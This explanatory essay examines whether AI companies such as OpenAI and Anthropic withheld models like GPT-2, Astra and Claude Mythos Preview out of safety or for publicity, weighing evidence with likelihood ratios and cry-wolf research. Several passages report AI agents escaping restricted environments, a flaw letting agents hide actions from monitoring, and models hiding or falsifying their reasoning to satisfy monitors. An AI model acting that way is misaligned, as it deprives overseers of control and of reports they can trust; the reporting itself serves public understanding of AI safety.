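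In August OpenAI halted some work because Astra might reach the Critical level, and by November it was selling two models with that rating. These decisions may be consistent, because the company had always meant the rating to trigger stronger safeguards, not a permanent ban. But outsiders then have to judge the safeguards, and filters on users' requests do not address the fault that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. Outsiders would need both models' results on the same tests of honesty and staying within instructions to know whether OpenAI fixed that fault or relaxed its standard.

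Some evidence suggests that the pauses had a real safety purpose. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the agents found several unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. The outside AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards for released products, but the reviewers had not verified this.

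OpenAI was slower to tell the public that the pause was over. It resumed training on 1 October and announced this on 23 October. A company that liked being seen as cautious might well delay such an announcement, but OpenAI may have been waiting for Brotli's developers to publish a fixed version.

### Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause

Anthropic greatly weakened its commitment to holding models back in 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had promised to pause developing stronger models if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version removed that promise on 24 February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

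This argument has some merit, but it makes restraint depend on the state of the competition. Companies are most tempted to cut corners when a competitor is close behind, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic changed the policy six weeks before it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview. The two decisions are consistent, since the promise was about developing models and Anthropic never said it would stop developing Mythos. But they suggest that in April Anthropic thought its competitive position allowed it to wait.

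Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise also fits poorly with the charge that it acts for publicity. If it cared mainly about looking safe, it would have kept a famous promise for as long as it could and quietly avoided situations where it applied. Instead it accepted headlines saying it had abandoned its principles.

OpenAI faced a similar complaint in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which judged whether models pose catastrophic risks. The company denied this and said the research leads for each risk now reported to Jain, according to ETV Bharat. A reorganisation fits either account. To tell which is right, outsiders would need to know whether the people assessing a model can still stop its release.

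### Keeping a dangerous model for oneself

When a company withholds a model from the public, its staff usually keep using it. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article published on 24 November, reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproved for more than 150 years. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped with hundreds of other proofs. A company therefore gives up less by withholding a model, because the model can still produce valuable research and impressive headlines.

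Whether internal use undermines the safety reason for withholding a model depends on the danger. Keeping the model among trusted employees makes sense if the fear is that criminals will use it to attack hospitals. It is much less reassuring if the fear is that the model will ignore its instructions, because the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI. Jain said that OpenAI wants its development to be safe everywhere but has an "extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users. That policy may be sensible for protecting customers, but it does not adequately address the possibility that a model will escape before it is released.

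An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. Anthropic seems to have disclosed the delay only when a reporter asked, so it is closer to the quiet restraint of 2022 than to the Mythos announcement. But without the model's name or the length of the delay, nobody outside the company can judge what the delay cost.

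### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that the prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders, listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors. This is a strong example for critics who think that fear attracts investors.

The phrase reveals less than it seems to because it appears in a prospectus. American law requires companies to tell investors about important risks, and shareholders who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out, so lawyers list everything they can think of. Anthropic had talked about extinction for years, and it would have been odd to leave it out of a prospectus. The phrase is also weak evidence that Anthropic's executives believe in the danger, since they lose almost nothing by including it.

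Dario Amodei's public remarks are more informative because nobody required him to make them. When Anthropic listed on Nasdaq, he repeated his view that the industry should limit the pace of AI development. In doing so, he told new shareholders that the technology was powerful, but also that their company might choose to grow more slowly.

Anthropic's share price does not clearly support the idea that alarm is good for business. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares fell below their offering price for the first time on 24 November, the day of the Axios article. The fall came before the market opened, and one morning's trading cannot show what caused it.

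### What anonymous insiders can show

The Axios article made a broader claim than any company announcement. Citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest unreleased models. The sources said these models had become hard or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

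The sources disagreed about what should happen next. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only products made with them. One of the page's headlines, "models too powerful to ever release", leaves out these disagreements, much as the 2019 headlines left out OpenAI's doubts about GPT-2.

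The article's one clear strength as evidence about motive is that employees told Axios their executives were out of touch with the risks, and that they feared the executives would put profits before safety. A company using its staff to spread hype would not ask them to say that. If the talk of danger were purely a sales pitch, we would also expect employees to see through it, but these employees were more worried than their employers sounded in public.

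The two dozen people may be sincere and still be wrong, however. They are a small fraction of the staff of two large companies, and those who are frightened are more likely to call a reporter. People "familiar with" the debates may also include some who work elsewhere. Employees of AI companies have spent years among colleagues who expect AI to become extremely powerful, and many own shares that are worth more if it does. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot tell which of them saw the tests and which only heard about them.

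Ed Zitron, whose subscription newsletter focuses on criticism of the AI industry, had made a similar objection to a named insider two months earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September and told the Wall Street Journal that AI companies were racing to build systems they would not be able to control. Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, replied that Coxon had offered few specific concerns and spoke of "poorly-programmed cloud software" as if it were an unstoppable creature. He quoted Emily Forlini of Fortune, who complained that Coxon had produced no emails or screenshots and named no project the company should shut down. Zitron also thought Coxon did not care about harms that had already happened, such as the role of chatbots in suicides.

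The demand for specifics is reasonable, and the Axios article only partly meets it. It describes kinds of misbehaviour but gives no specific test, date or model that others could check. Zitron's argument about motives is weaker. He suggests that a charity or public relations firm set up one of Coxon's interviews, but that would not make the interview insincere.

His description of the technology also supports the pauses more than he may have intended. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face were badly made software running on poorly secured computers, OpenAI should have switched them off and fixed the security before running them again, whether or not it believed that AI could one day threaten humanity.

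## What evidence could show whether the motive was safety or publicity?

The claim that a company withheld a model for publicity implies that it would have acted differently in other circumstances. One question is whether it would have withheld the model if it had expected the publicity to bring it no customers, investors or prestige. The question is about gain because even a sincere warning has to be publicized. Another is whether it would have withheld the model if its own staff had thought the model harmless. This depends on what the staff believed, since people can act sincerely on a danger that turns out not to exist.

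The two answers can combine in four ways:

| Withheld without the gain from publicity? | Withheld without the believed danger? | What moved the company |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Safety; any publicity was a by-product |
| No | Yes | Publicity; the danger was a pretext |
| No | No | Both; neither was enough alone |
| Yes | Yes | Either was enough alone, or something else decided it |

Accusers and defenders mostly argue about the first two rows, but mixed cases are likely because several people usually have to agree before a company withholds a model. In the third row, a chief executive might worry about a model but accept two months of lost sales only because the announcement should attract new customers. In the fourth, a company short of chips might have withheld the model regardless of what its staff believed or newspapers wrote. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview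 says the company decided against general release "largely" because of the model's hacking skills, which leaves room for another reason, although the document doesn't name one.

These answers concern the decision to withhold the model, not the way the company announced it.

### How much should each fact count?

Outsiders can't observe what the company would have done without the publicity or the danger, so they have to infer its motive from what it did. A fact helps only if it is more likely under one motive than the other. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the chance of seeing the fact if the company acted for safety by the chance of seeing it if the company acted for publicity. A ratio above 1 favours safety, and a ratio below 1 favours publicity. Readers can multiply their initial odds of safety over publicity by this ratio to get their new odds.

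The numbers in this example are invented. A company briefs reporters before announcing that it will withhold a model, delays the model at some cost, and releases it a few months later. Suppose that 40 per cent of companies acting for safety would brief reporters this way, compared with 80 per cent of those seeking publicity. The ratio of safety to publicity for the briefing is 1/2. If 60 per cent of the first group would accept such a costly delay, but only 20 per cent of the second, the ratio for the delay is 3. If both groups are equally likely to release the model eventually, the ratio for the release is 1.

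A reader who starts with even odds multiplies 1 by 1/2, 3 and 1, and ends at 1.5 to 1 in favour of safety, a probability of 60 per cent. A more suspicious reader who starts at 1 to 4 ends at 0.375 to 1, or about 27 per cent. The two read the evidence the same way but disagree because they began with different opinions of the company.

The multiplication works only if each fact adds something new. With GPT-2, the big newspaper stories appeared at the same time because OpenAI had briefed journalists under an embargo. Once a reader has counted the briefing, the timing should therefore have a ratio of about 1. Counting the briefing, the timing and the excited headlines as three separate halvings gives 1/8 instead of 1/2, and lowers the 60 per cent in the example to 27. A defender can make the same mistake by counting the delay, the lost sales and the customers who went elsewhere separately, which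 raises the 60 per cent to 93.

The example also includes only two motives, safety and publicity. A company without enough chips would delay its model too, so a delay can be evidence for safety over publicity without being evidence for safety over a chip shortage.

### When is a sacrifice convincing?

The idea that an action can reveal a hidden quality if it is harder for people who lack that quality comes from the economist Michael Spence. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises his 1973 model, in which an employer cannot tell able job applicants from less able ones. The employer offers a high wage to applicants with a certain level of education and a lower wage to everyone else. If getting that education is sufficiently harder for the less able, only the able will find it worthwhile, so the employer can tell the two groups apart. If it is about equally hard for everyone,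 the less able will get it too and the employer learns nothing.

Sincere and insincere companies lose the same sales by withholding a model, but a sincere company also values preventing the harm it thinks the model would do. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delay costs $300 million in sales and earns $100 million in goodwill. A company that cares only about money would not delay, because it would lose $200 million. A company that would pay $250 million to prevent the harm would delay, so the delay is good evidence that a company cares about preventing harm. But if the goodwill is worth $400 million, both companies will delay and outsiders cannot tell them apart.

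AI companies have some reason to expect caution to earn customers' goodwill. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Dario Amodei's view that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. DRJ, a trade publication on disaster recovery, argues that warnings about AI appeal to heads of security, who think in terms of threats, and to compliance staff, who want written proof before signing a contract that somebody considered the danger. Neither source measures how many sales caution brings in. Customers who like controllable models may still not like a supplier that refuses to sell its best one.

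Delaying a release can also cost a company revenue. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious competitors. More than 80 per cent of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, and no leading company had stayed ahead of the market for long. A company that holds back its best model for two months may therefore lose much of the time it has to sell that model before a better one appears. The loss is smaller if the company has other new models to sell or too few chips to serve more customers.

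CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions that will harm the sender if it fails to keep its word. It describes four kinds. A company can make a public promise, spend money it can't recover on something like a testing facility, or take on a continuing expense, such as regular verification of its systems. It can also spend money up front on something that may later earn it back, such as research into making models easier to interpret. Withholding a model resembles this last kind if a better reputation later makes up for the lost sales. CSET also notes that companies may think about costs differently from governments, so officials may be impressed by a sacrifice that the company regards as ordinary marketing spending.

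A company's promise to make sacrifices for safety is weaker evidence of its motive than an actual sacrifice. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", as IBTimes UK reported, but Anthropic gave up very little by saying so.

### Which evidence discriminates best?

Private documents written before the company decided to withhold the model are the best evidence because they may record its reasons. A message about how warning of the model's dangers would affect investors would point to publicity, and one overruling a sales director who wanted to launch would point to safety. Such documents can still be misleading, because lawyers choose which ones the public sees and managers who expect a lawsuit may write with a judge in mind.

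Outsiders who lack a company's private documents can still compare what it tells different audiences. If it uses fear to win investors, it should sound most frightening when it addresses them. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's prospectus was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", along with the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that the company wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal business. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives a different impression, because nearly a third of the 335 pages concern risk and some describe blackmail by AI models. However, long lists of risks are routine in prospectuses, so the tone is better evidence than the length.

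The next kind of evidence is precautions that a company expects nobody to hear about, since a desire for publicity cannot explain them. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) similarly recommends looking beyond stated commitments to the "natural" signals that organisations give off in their ordinary work. The Mythos system card describes a small example. In February, before the public knew of the model, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of an early version before letting staff use it widely, in case it damaged the company's own systems. It was the first time Anthropic had done this with a model. The review was short, and it concerned the model's own behaviour, not use by criminals. It does suggest that people inside the company took the model's power seriously, though Anthropic later published the story itself.

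The cost of withholding a model is nearly as informative when outsiders can estimate it. The estimate has to subtract any goodwill the company expected to gain, and it has to rely on what the company knew when it decided, because a loss the company didn't expect isn't evidence of its motive.

A company's advance commitments can show that it did not invent its reason for withholding a particular model, but only if they are specific. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to publish less but named no ability that would lead it to withhold a model, so it could have cited the charter for almost any decision. Companies can also rewrite specific commitments. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped a promise not to release any model that posed more than a "medium risk". Some experts praised the new rules as clearer, while others objected.

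Anthropic stated in a footnote to the Mythos system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the model. The company therefore cannot say it was following a rule it had set earlier, but it did choose to give up general sales that its own policy allowed. Anthropic's staff first got an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the same day the company removed its promise to pause from the policy. The timing could mean Anthropic loosened the rules because a stronger model had arrived, though nothing public connects the two events, and completely rewriting such a policy probably takes much longer than the first tests of one model.

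Terms of access are stronger evidence when they do not fit the stated danger than when they do. If a company says it fears hackers but sells its model to anyone who can pay, there is reason to doubt that safety was its motive. Terms that fit the danger could come from a sincere company or from one that has noticed that sensible terms make a warning more believable. Anthropic's contracts limited its partners to using Mythos Preview for cybersecurity, which fits the danger it described, but a company seeking publicity could easily write the same clause.

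A company's behavior after rivals catch up is weak evidence of whether it withheld a model for safety or publicity, because both motives predict a release. Once people can get a similar model elsewhere, withholding one protects them less and attracts less attention. In May 2019 OpenAI said that many others could already train something like its medium-sized GPT-2, and that this had influenced its decision to publish that version. A company seeking publicity might have published at the same point. A release at that stage is better evidence against the charge that a company was protecting trade secrets, because such a company has little reason to give away its weights just because a competitor has caught up.

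Outsiders can learn more from what a company changes before the release. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing Fable 5 in June because it felt more confident in its guardrails. The launch was also less sudden than Anthropic's post of 2 June made it look. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that day that the company had recently announced plans to release comparable models widely "in the coming weeks" and had described "swift progress" on safeguards. Dated results from Anthropic's attempts to break the safeguards between April and June would show whether they improved in that time.

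Outside testing is the weakest evidence of motive, although it is the best evidence of whether a model is dangerous. It helps show motive mainly when a company invites testers before its announcement, because a company that exaggerates the danger then risks being exposed. A company can reduce that risk by choosing friendly testers or limiting what they may publish.

Applied to the two best-known cases, the tests give these results:

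| Evidence | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Private documents | A senior employee later described fear of misuse and a wish to set an example; leans towards safety, with publicity for a policy idea | No messages about the decision are public |
| Silence | OpenAI briefed reporters in advance; leans slightly towards publicity | A leak came first, then a prominent announcement; the quiet February review leans slightly towards safety |
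| Costs | OpenAI had no product to sell, so it lost little; says little | Two months without general sales and up to $100 million in credits; leans towards safety, less so if chips were short |
| Advance commitments | The 2018 charter expected less publishing but set no threshold; leans slightly towards safety | The company's policy did not require the decision; says little |
| Terms of access | Reporters tried the full model before most researchers could; leans towards publicity | Partners could use it only for cybersecurity, and many maintained important software; leans slightly towards safety |
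| Conduct once rivals caught up | OpenAI kept to its staged plan after larger models appeared; fits a wish to set an example | Anthropic waited for safeguards after OpenAI released GPT-5.5; leans slightly towards safety, but also fits a chip shortage |
| Outside testing | Independent researchers could not test the full model before the announcement; leans slightly towards publicity | Outside groups, including government bodies, tested it before the announcement; leans slightly towards safety |

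Several of these entries overlap, so adding up the rows would give a false result. OpenAI's early briefing of reporters appears under both silence and terms of access, and a shortage of chips would weaken two of the entries for Mythos.

GPT-2 also shows why the first question has to be about gain and not attention, because nobody can set an example in secret.

### Sincere errors and convenient beliefs

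Parmy Olson, in her Straits Times column on the marketing of AI, recalls that OpenAI eventually distributed GPT-2 and "nothing happened beyond stirring greater intrigue" about its work. That outcome is evidence against the danger, but much weaker evidence that OpenAI was insincere. Suppose a company thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing great harm and holds it back for that reason. Even if the estimate is exactly right, no harm would occur in 19 cases out of 20. It is therefore fairer to judge the company by whether its estimate was reasonable on the information it had than by whether the harm occurred.

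A warning that leads to repairs can also remove the evidence that it was justified. Programmers repaired a great deal of software before 1 January 2000, and when few serious failures followed, many people concluded that the alarm had been false. If Anthropic's partners fix a flaw before criminals find it, nobody will know what an attack would have done. A company could say the same about a danger that never existed, so companies should have to point to particular flaws and repairs, as Mozilla did with Firefox.

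An accurate warning does not prove good faith, because a company can exploit a real danger for publicity as easily as an imaginary one. The AI Security Institute's tests support much of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos Preview's ability to attack networks. It would still be evidence of exploitation if Anthropic had claimed more than its own tests supported or left out a fact that made the result less alarming. The Mythos system card does not seem written to frighten people about everything. It says that catastrophic risks remain low, and that the risk from new chemical and biological weapons would probably stay low even if Anthropic released the model to everyone. But it also calls the improvement in the model's abilities "striking" more than once, wording that could also serve as publicity.

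Self-deception is harder to deal with because it makes the second of the two questions unreliable. People tend to examine unwelcome conclusions more closely than welcome ones. Staff at an AI company may sincerely come to believe that their model is dangerous partly because the belief makes their work important and their shares valuable. They would have released the model if they had thought it harmless, so the test puts them in the safety row. It is therefore also necessary to ask whether they would have reached the same conclusion if it had been bad for the company.

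One way to judge a company's motive is to check whether it ever reaches conclusions that hurt it. Anthropic warned of grave danger in April, when it had no version ready for general sale, and judged its safeguards robust in June, when it had one. It may have built the safeguards in between. But both judgements suited the company at the time, and its executives could have believed them without noticing the influence of self-interest. A company can reduce this problem by setting the threshold for release before testing and by giving the decision to people whose pay does not depend on it.

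Self-deception can also lead a company to underestimate a danger, because the profitable belief is often that a model is safe enough to sell. An accuser who cites self-interest only when a company warns of danger is applying the argument selectively.

Accusers have interests too, so the same questions apply to them. Would Sam Altman have called the Mythos announcement marketing if OpenAI had not been competing with Anthropic, or if he had thought the danger was as great as Anthropic claimed? Independent critics sell no rival model, but they may have earlier predictions to defend or readers who expect suspicion. These interests are a reason to check what accusers say, but not to dismiss it. An Anthropic memo about using fear to win customers would be equally strong evidence whether it came from Altman or from someone with no stake.

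### Does motive matter if the warning is true?

Rejecting a claim because of its source is called the genetic fallacy. A flaw in Firefox exists whether Anthropic looked for it to protect the public or to impress investors. Mozilla could examine the code itself, and once it had confirmed and fixed the bugs, people could accept that they were real without judging Anthropic's motives.

Motive matters when outsiders have to take the company's word, as they did for most of the flaws Anthropic reported in April and for the full GPT-2 in February 2019. In both cases the company's statement was a large part of the evidence, and its value depended on how likely the company was to say the same about a harmless model.

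Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a candid company would call a dangerous model dangerous 90 per cent of the time and a harmless one dangerous 10 per cent of the time. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 9, so a reader who started at even odds should now think it 90 per cent likely that the model is dangerous. An alarmist company would give the warning 90 per cent of the time in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the reader should stay at even odds. A reader who completely distrusts the company therefore has reason to ignore the warning, but not to conclude that the model is harmless.

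Most readers are somewhere between the two. Someone who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the company is candid should give its warning a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, which raises a 50 per cent estimate of the danger to 68 per cent. For someone who puts the chance of candour at 27 per cent, the ratio is about 1.3 and the estimate rises to 57 per cent. Although they are 33 points apart on the company's candour, the two readers are only 11 points apart on the danger. One independent test with a ratio of 9 would raise their estimates to 95 and 92 per cent, so their disagreement about the company would hardly affect their view of the danger.

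Some decisions cannot be tested this way. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it cannot guarantee it will spot every ability it should restrict. Outsiders who cannot see the model or the test results have no bug to confirm or code to run, so they have to decide how far to trust the people making those calls.

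## How has the suspicion affected the reception of later warnings?

Jack Clark defended the slow release of GPT-2 by saying that the AI field would one day need past examples of how to handle dangerous research. GPT-2 became an example, but many people now cite it as a false alarm. The day after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview, surprisetalk (2026), a user of the technology forum Hacker News, posted a seven-year-old Slate article under the title *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. One reader replied with a list of similar episodes at OpenAI and asked somebody to compile them. This reader loved OpenAI's programming tool but was tired of the company's exaggerations.

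On 9 June, the day Claude Fable 5 went on sale, AbuAssar (2026) posted another old article about GPT-2 to the same forum. One reader thought OpenAI had been more justified in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generators would do, than Anthropic was in 2026. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning, and someone replied that it was "almost impossible". These comments show how readily GPT-2 came to mind, but not how many people found the comparison convincing.

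Columnists also made the comparison to GPT-2. Parmy Olson did so in The Straits Times, but she also called Anthropic's evidence unsettling and said the warnings were difficult to judge without any insight into the model. Marcus was less cautious. In June he referred to "the original 2019 GPT-2 is too dangerous to release blog post" and listed Dario Amodei as one of its authors, so his readers would naturally think Amodei had called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. Amodei did help write the post, but it never used that phrase.

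People who believed Anthropic also repeated the phrase. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes it as OpenAI's, then argues that Anthropic had much better evidence than OpenAI did in 2019. The article quotes the software developer Simon Willison, who called such announcements "a great way to build buzz" but expected Anthropic's caution to be warranted.

Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* says that no major developer had judged a system too dangerous for the public since GPT-2. This overlooks Voicebox, a voice-imitating model that Meta withheld in 2023 because people might misuse it. Nobody can call Voicebox a false alarm, because the public never had the chance to misuse it. The record of past warnings is biased toward false alarms, because we find out whether a model is harmless only after its release, and companies are more likely to release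 models they have come to think are safe.

Even without this bias, one false alarm should change a reader's mind only moderately. Suppose a reader has no idea how often such warnings prove right and thinks every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. That reader should give the first warning a 50 per cent chance of being right. If it proves wrong, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, gives the next warning a 33 per cent chance. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but a one-in-three chance of a serious danger is still worth attention. The calculation assumes that both warnings had equally good support.

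### What people do after false alarms

The belief that false alarms make people ignore real ones is called the cry-wolf effect. Much of the research on it concerns tornadoes, because about three out of four American tornado warnings are false alarms.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 people in counties that had received tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010. Within a month of each event, they asked people what they had done. People were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms. For each ten-point rise in the percentage of false alarms, the odds of someone taking any protective action fell by about 18 per cent. If 60 people in 100 would have acted before such a rise, about 55 would act after it.

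The researchers believed this was the first quantitative evidence of a direct link between false alarms and protective behaviour, and urged readers to interpret it with great caution. Most earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes had found no cry-wolf effect. Some more recent studies had, including an analysis of casualty records that found tornadoes hurt more people in areas with more false alarms.

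Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to a different conclusion after surveying 4,162 people online in the southeastern United States. The actual percentage of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they had acted on a tornado warning, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted. Asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, while 38 per cent said they would second-guess them. The researchers concluded that worries about public complacency "may be overblown". However, very few participants lived in places with reliable warnings. In the average participant's county, about 87 per cent of warnings had been false, so the study could not easily show how people behave where most warnings are right.

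Unlike surveys, experiments can rule out other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (2015), LeClerc and Joslyn asked participants to decide, over a series of winter nights, whether to pay for salting a town's roads. Participants received a temperature forecast and advice from a computer program that sometimes raised false alarms. A press release carried by InsuranceNewsNet, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, reports that the study had 354 participants and found a significant but moderate cry-wolf effect. Lim and colleagues cite the same study as finding that fewer false alarms did not significantly improve compliance. Both summaries could be right if people react to a large difference in false alarms but not to a small one.

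Studies of drivers conflict in a similar way. According to *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, drivers in some simulator studies paid less attention to collision warnings that were often false, while in others the number of false alarms made little difference.

False alarms can strongly reduce a particular community's trust in later warnings. Nautilus describes the American town of Carnation, where an evacuation siren repeatedly went off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on high ground and waited for residents to join him, but nobody came. One resident said she no longer trusted the siren and would wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

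This research suggests that repeated false alarms sometimes reduce people's response to warnings, usually by a modest amount. It does not support the idea that one false alarm makes people ignore the next warning.

### How an AI company differs from a weather forecaster

When a weather service issues a false alarm, most people will assume that it made a mistake. An AI company sells the technology it warns about, so people can also suspect that its false alarm was meant to attract customers or investors. The tornado surveys suggest that this difference matters. About 41 per cent of Trainor and colleagues' respondents defined a false alarm as a reasonable warning about something that then didn't happen. Another 35 per cent defined it as a warning issued without good cause, and some of them thought the forecasters had lied. People who cite GPT-2 as a publicity stunt are describing a false alarm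 in this second sense.

People in tornado country also receive many warnings and can usually see within hours whether a storm has hit them. AI companies have withheld only a few models for safety reasons since 2019, and the harm they feared might take years to appear or never become visible. Most people have therefore learned about GPT-2 from retellings, which they can't check against their own experience. Even with direct experience, people in both tornado surveys had impressions of how often warnings were false that bore little or no relation to the real rate in their county. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer. If readers of AI news behave the same way, their distrust of a company may shape their memory of its past warnings as well as result from it.

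A company, unlike a tornado forecaster, can prevent some of the harm it predicts, so a successful precaution may look like a false alarm. Volcano warnings are a closer comparison, because an evacuation is expensive and people remember it if there is no eruption. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that people later considered the 1976–77 evacuation around the Caribbean volcano La Soufrière justified, although the feared eruption never came. Authorities that failed to warn of other eruptions faced lasting criticism. The paper also cites evidence that forecasters can keep their credibility by being open about uncertainty. OpenAI was open about its uncertainty in 2019, but this did not protect its reputation, because many of the headlines omitted the uncertainty.

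The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, who said that software maintainers used to receive AI-written security reports that were so obviously wrong that they found them funny and did not worry about them. Then, about a month before he spoke, the reports became good and "the world switched". Despite the earlier false alarms, the maintainers changed their minds quickly because they could check each new report against the code, which most people cannot do with an AI company's warning.

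### Researchers and the rules of publication

GPT-2 started a debate among AI researchers about when to publish work that could be misused. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the arguments changed. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2 because he thought such models weren't dangerous. When his own team published a model in full, he said that these models did carry dangers, but he still favoured publishing them because researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

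Socher's second argument came from computer security, where experts have long held that publishing a flaw helps people fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe accepted this for software, because programmers can often repair a flaw within weeks and send the repair to users automatically. They doubted that it held for AI research in general, since some kinds of misuse have no such remedy. That doubt applies less to Mythos Preview, since programmers can repair the software flaws it finds. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed that researchers compare how much a publication would help attackers and defenders. They argued that publication helps attackers most when the attackers are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves.

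Shevlane and Dafoe also answered one of the main complaints about GPT-2, that withholding a model is useless because someone else will soon publish a similar one. If every laboratory reasoned this way, none would ever withhold a model, so Shevlane and Dafoe advised researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt.

Several groups then tried to turn the debate into rules. The Partnership on AI began a project on publication norms with OpenAI in 2019 and issued recommendations for responsible publication in 2021. In 2022, Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford proposed a review board to help developers decide how to release large models. The same year, Shevlane recommended "structured access", meaning access through controlled services like the API OpenAI had offered for GPT-3 since 2020.

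Companies commonly adopted structured access but not the review board. Anthropic and OpenAI made their own decisions about restricting Mythos Preview and Astra. The Decoder reports that after GPT-2 the industry mostly stopped withholding models and instead tested them, added safeguards and released them. Companies may have done this partly to avoid the ridicule OpenAI had suffered, but nobody has documented that motive. They also had a sufficient commercial reason, because they can charge for models they release.

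### The same administration distrusted and heeded Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a technology investor and then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He meant that Anthropic was frightening governments into passing rules that would benefit it. Sacks was replying to a post by Clark, and he blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Amodei rebutted the accusation and said his views were in line with those of Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

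Six months later, senior officials in the same administration acted at once on a warning from Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of the largest American banks to a meeting at the Treasury about the risks from Mythos and similar models. They met on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Those summoned included the chief executives of Citigroup, Bank of America, Wells Fargo, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs. The Bank of Canada held a similar meeting that Friday, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning one.

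These officials had no obvious wish to help Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the two were fighting over the label in court that same week. Some of Bloomberg's sources said Powell's presence showed that the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to the dispute.

But Bessent and Powell might have called the meeting even if they had thought Anthropic's warning was probably exaggerated. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) quotes Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, who said the bankers were already in town and that Bessent wanted to make sure they knew of the risks. A meeting takes little effort, while a regulator who ignored a warning before a serious attack on a bank would face lasting criticism.

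Hassett also told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had said it was discussing Mythos with the government, but in its announcement it presented the decision to withhold the model as its own. If Hassett was right, officials had influenced that decision as well as reacting to it. But he may have overstated the government's role. When Anthropic released Fable 5 two months later, the government forced it off the market within days, which would be odd if the two had already agreed on when it was safe to release.

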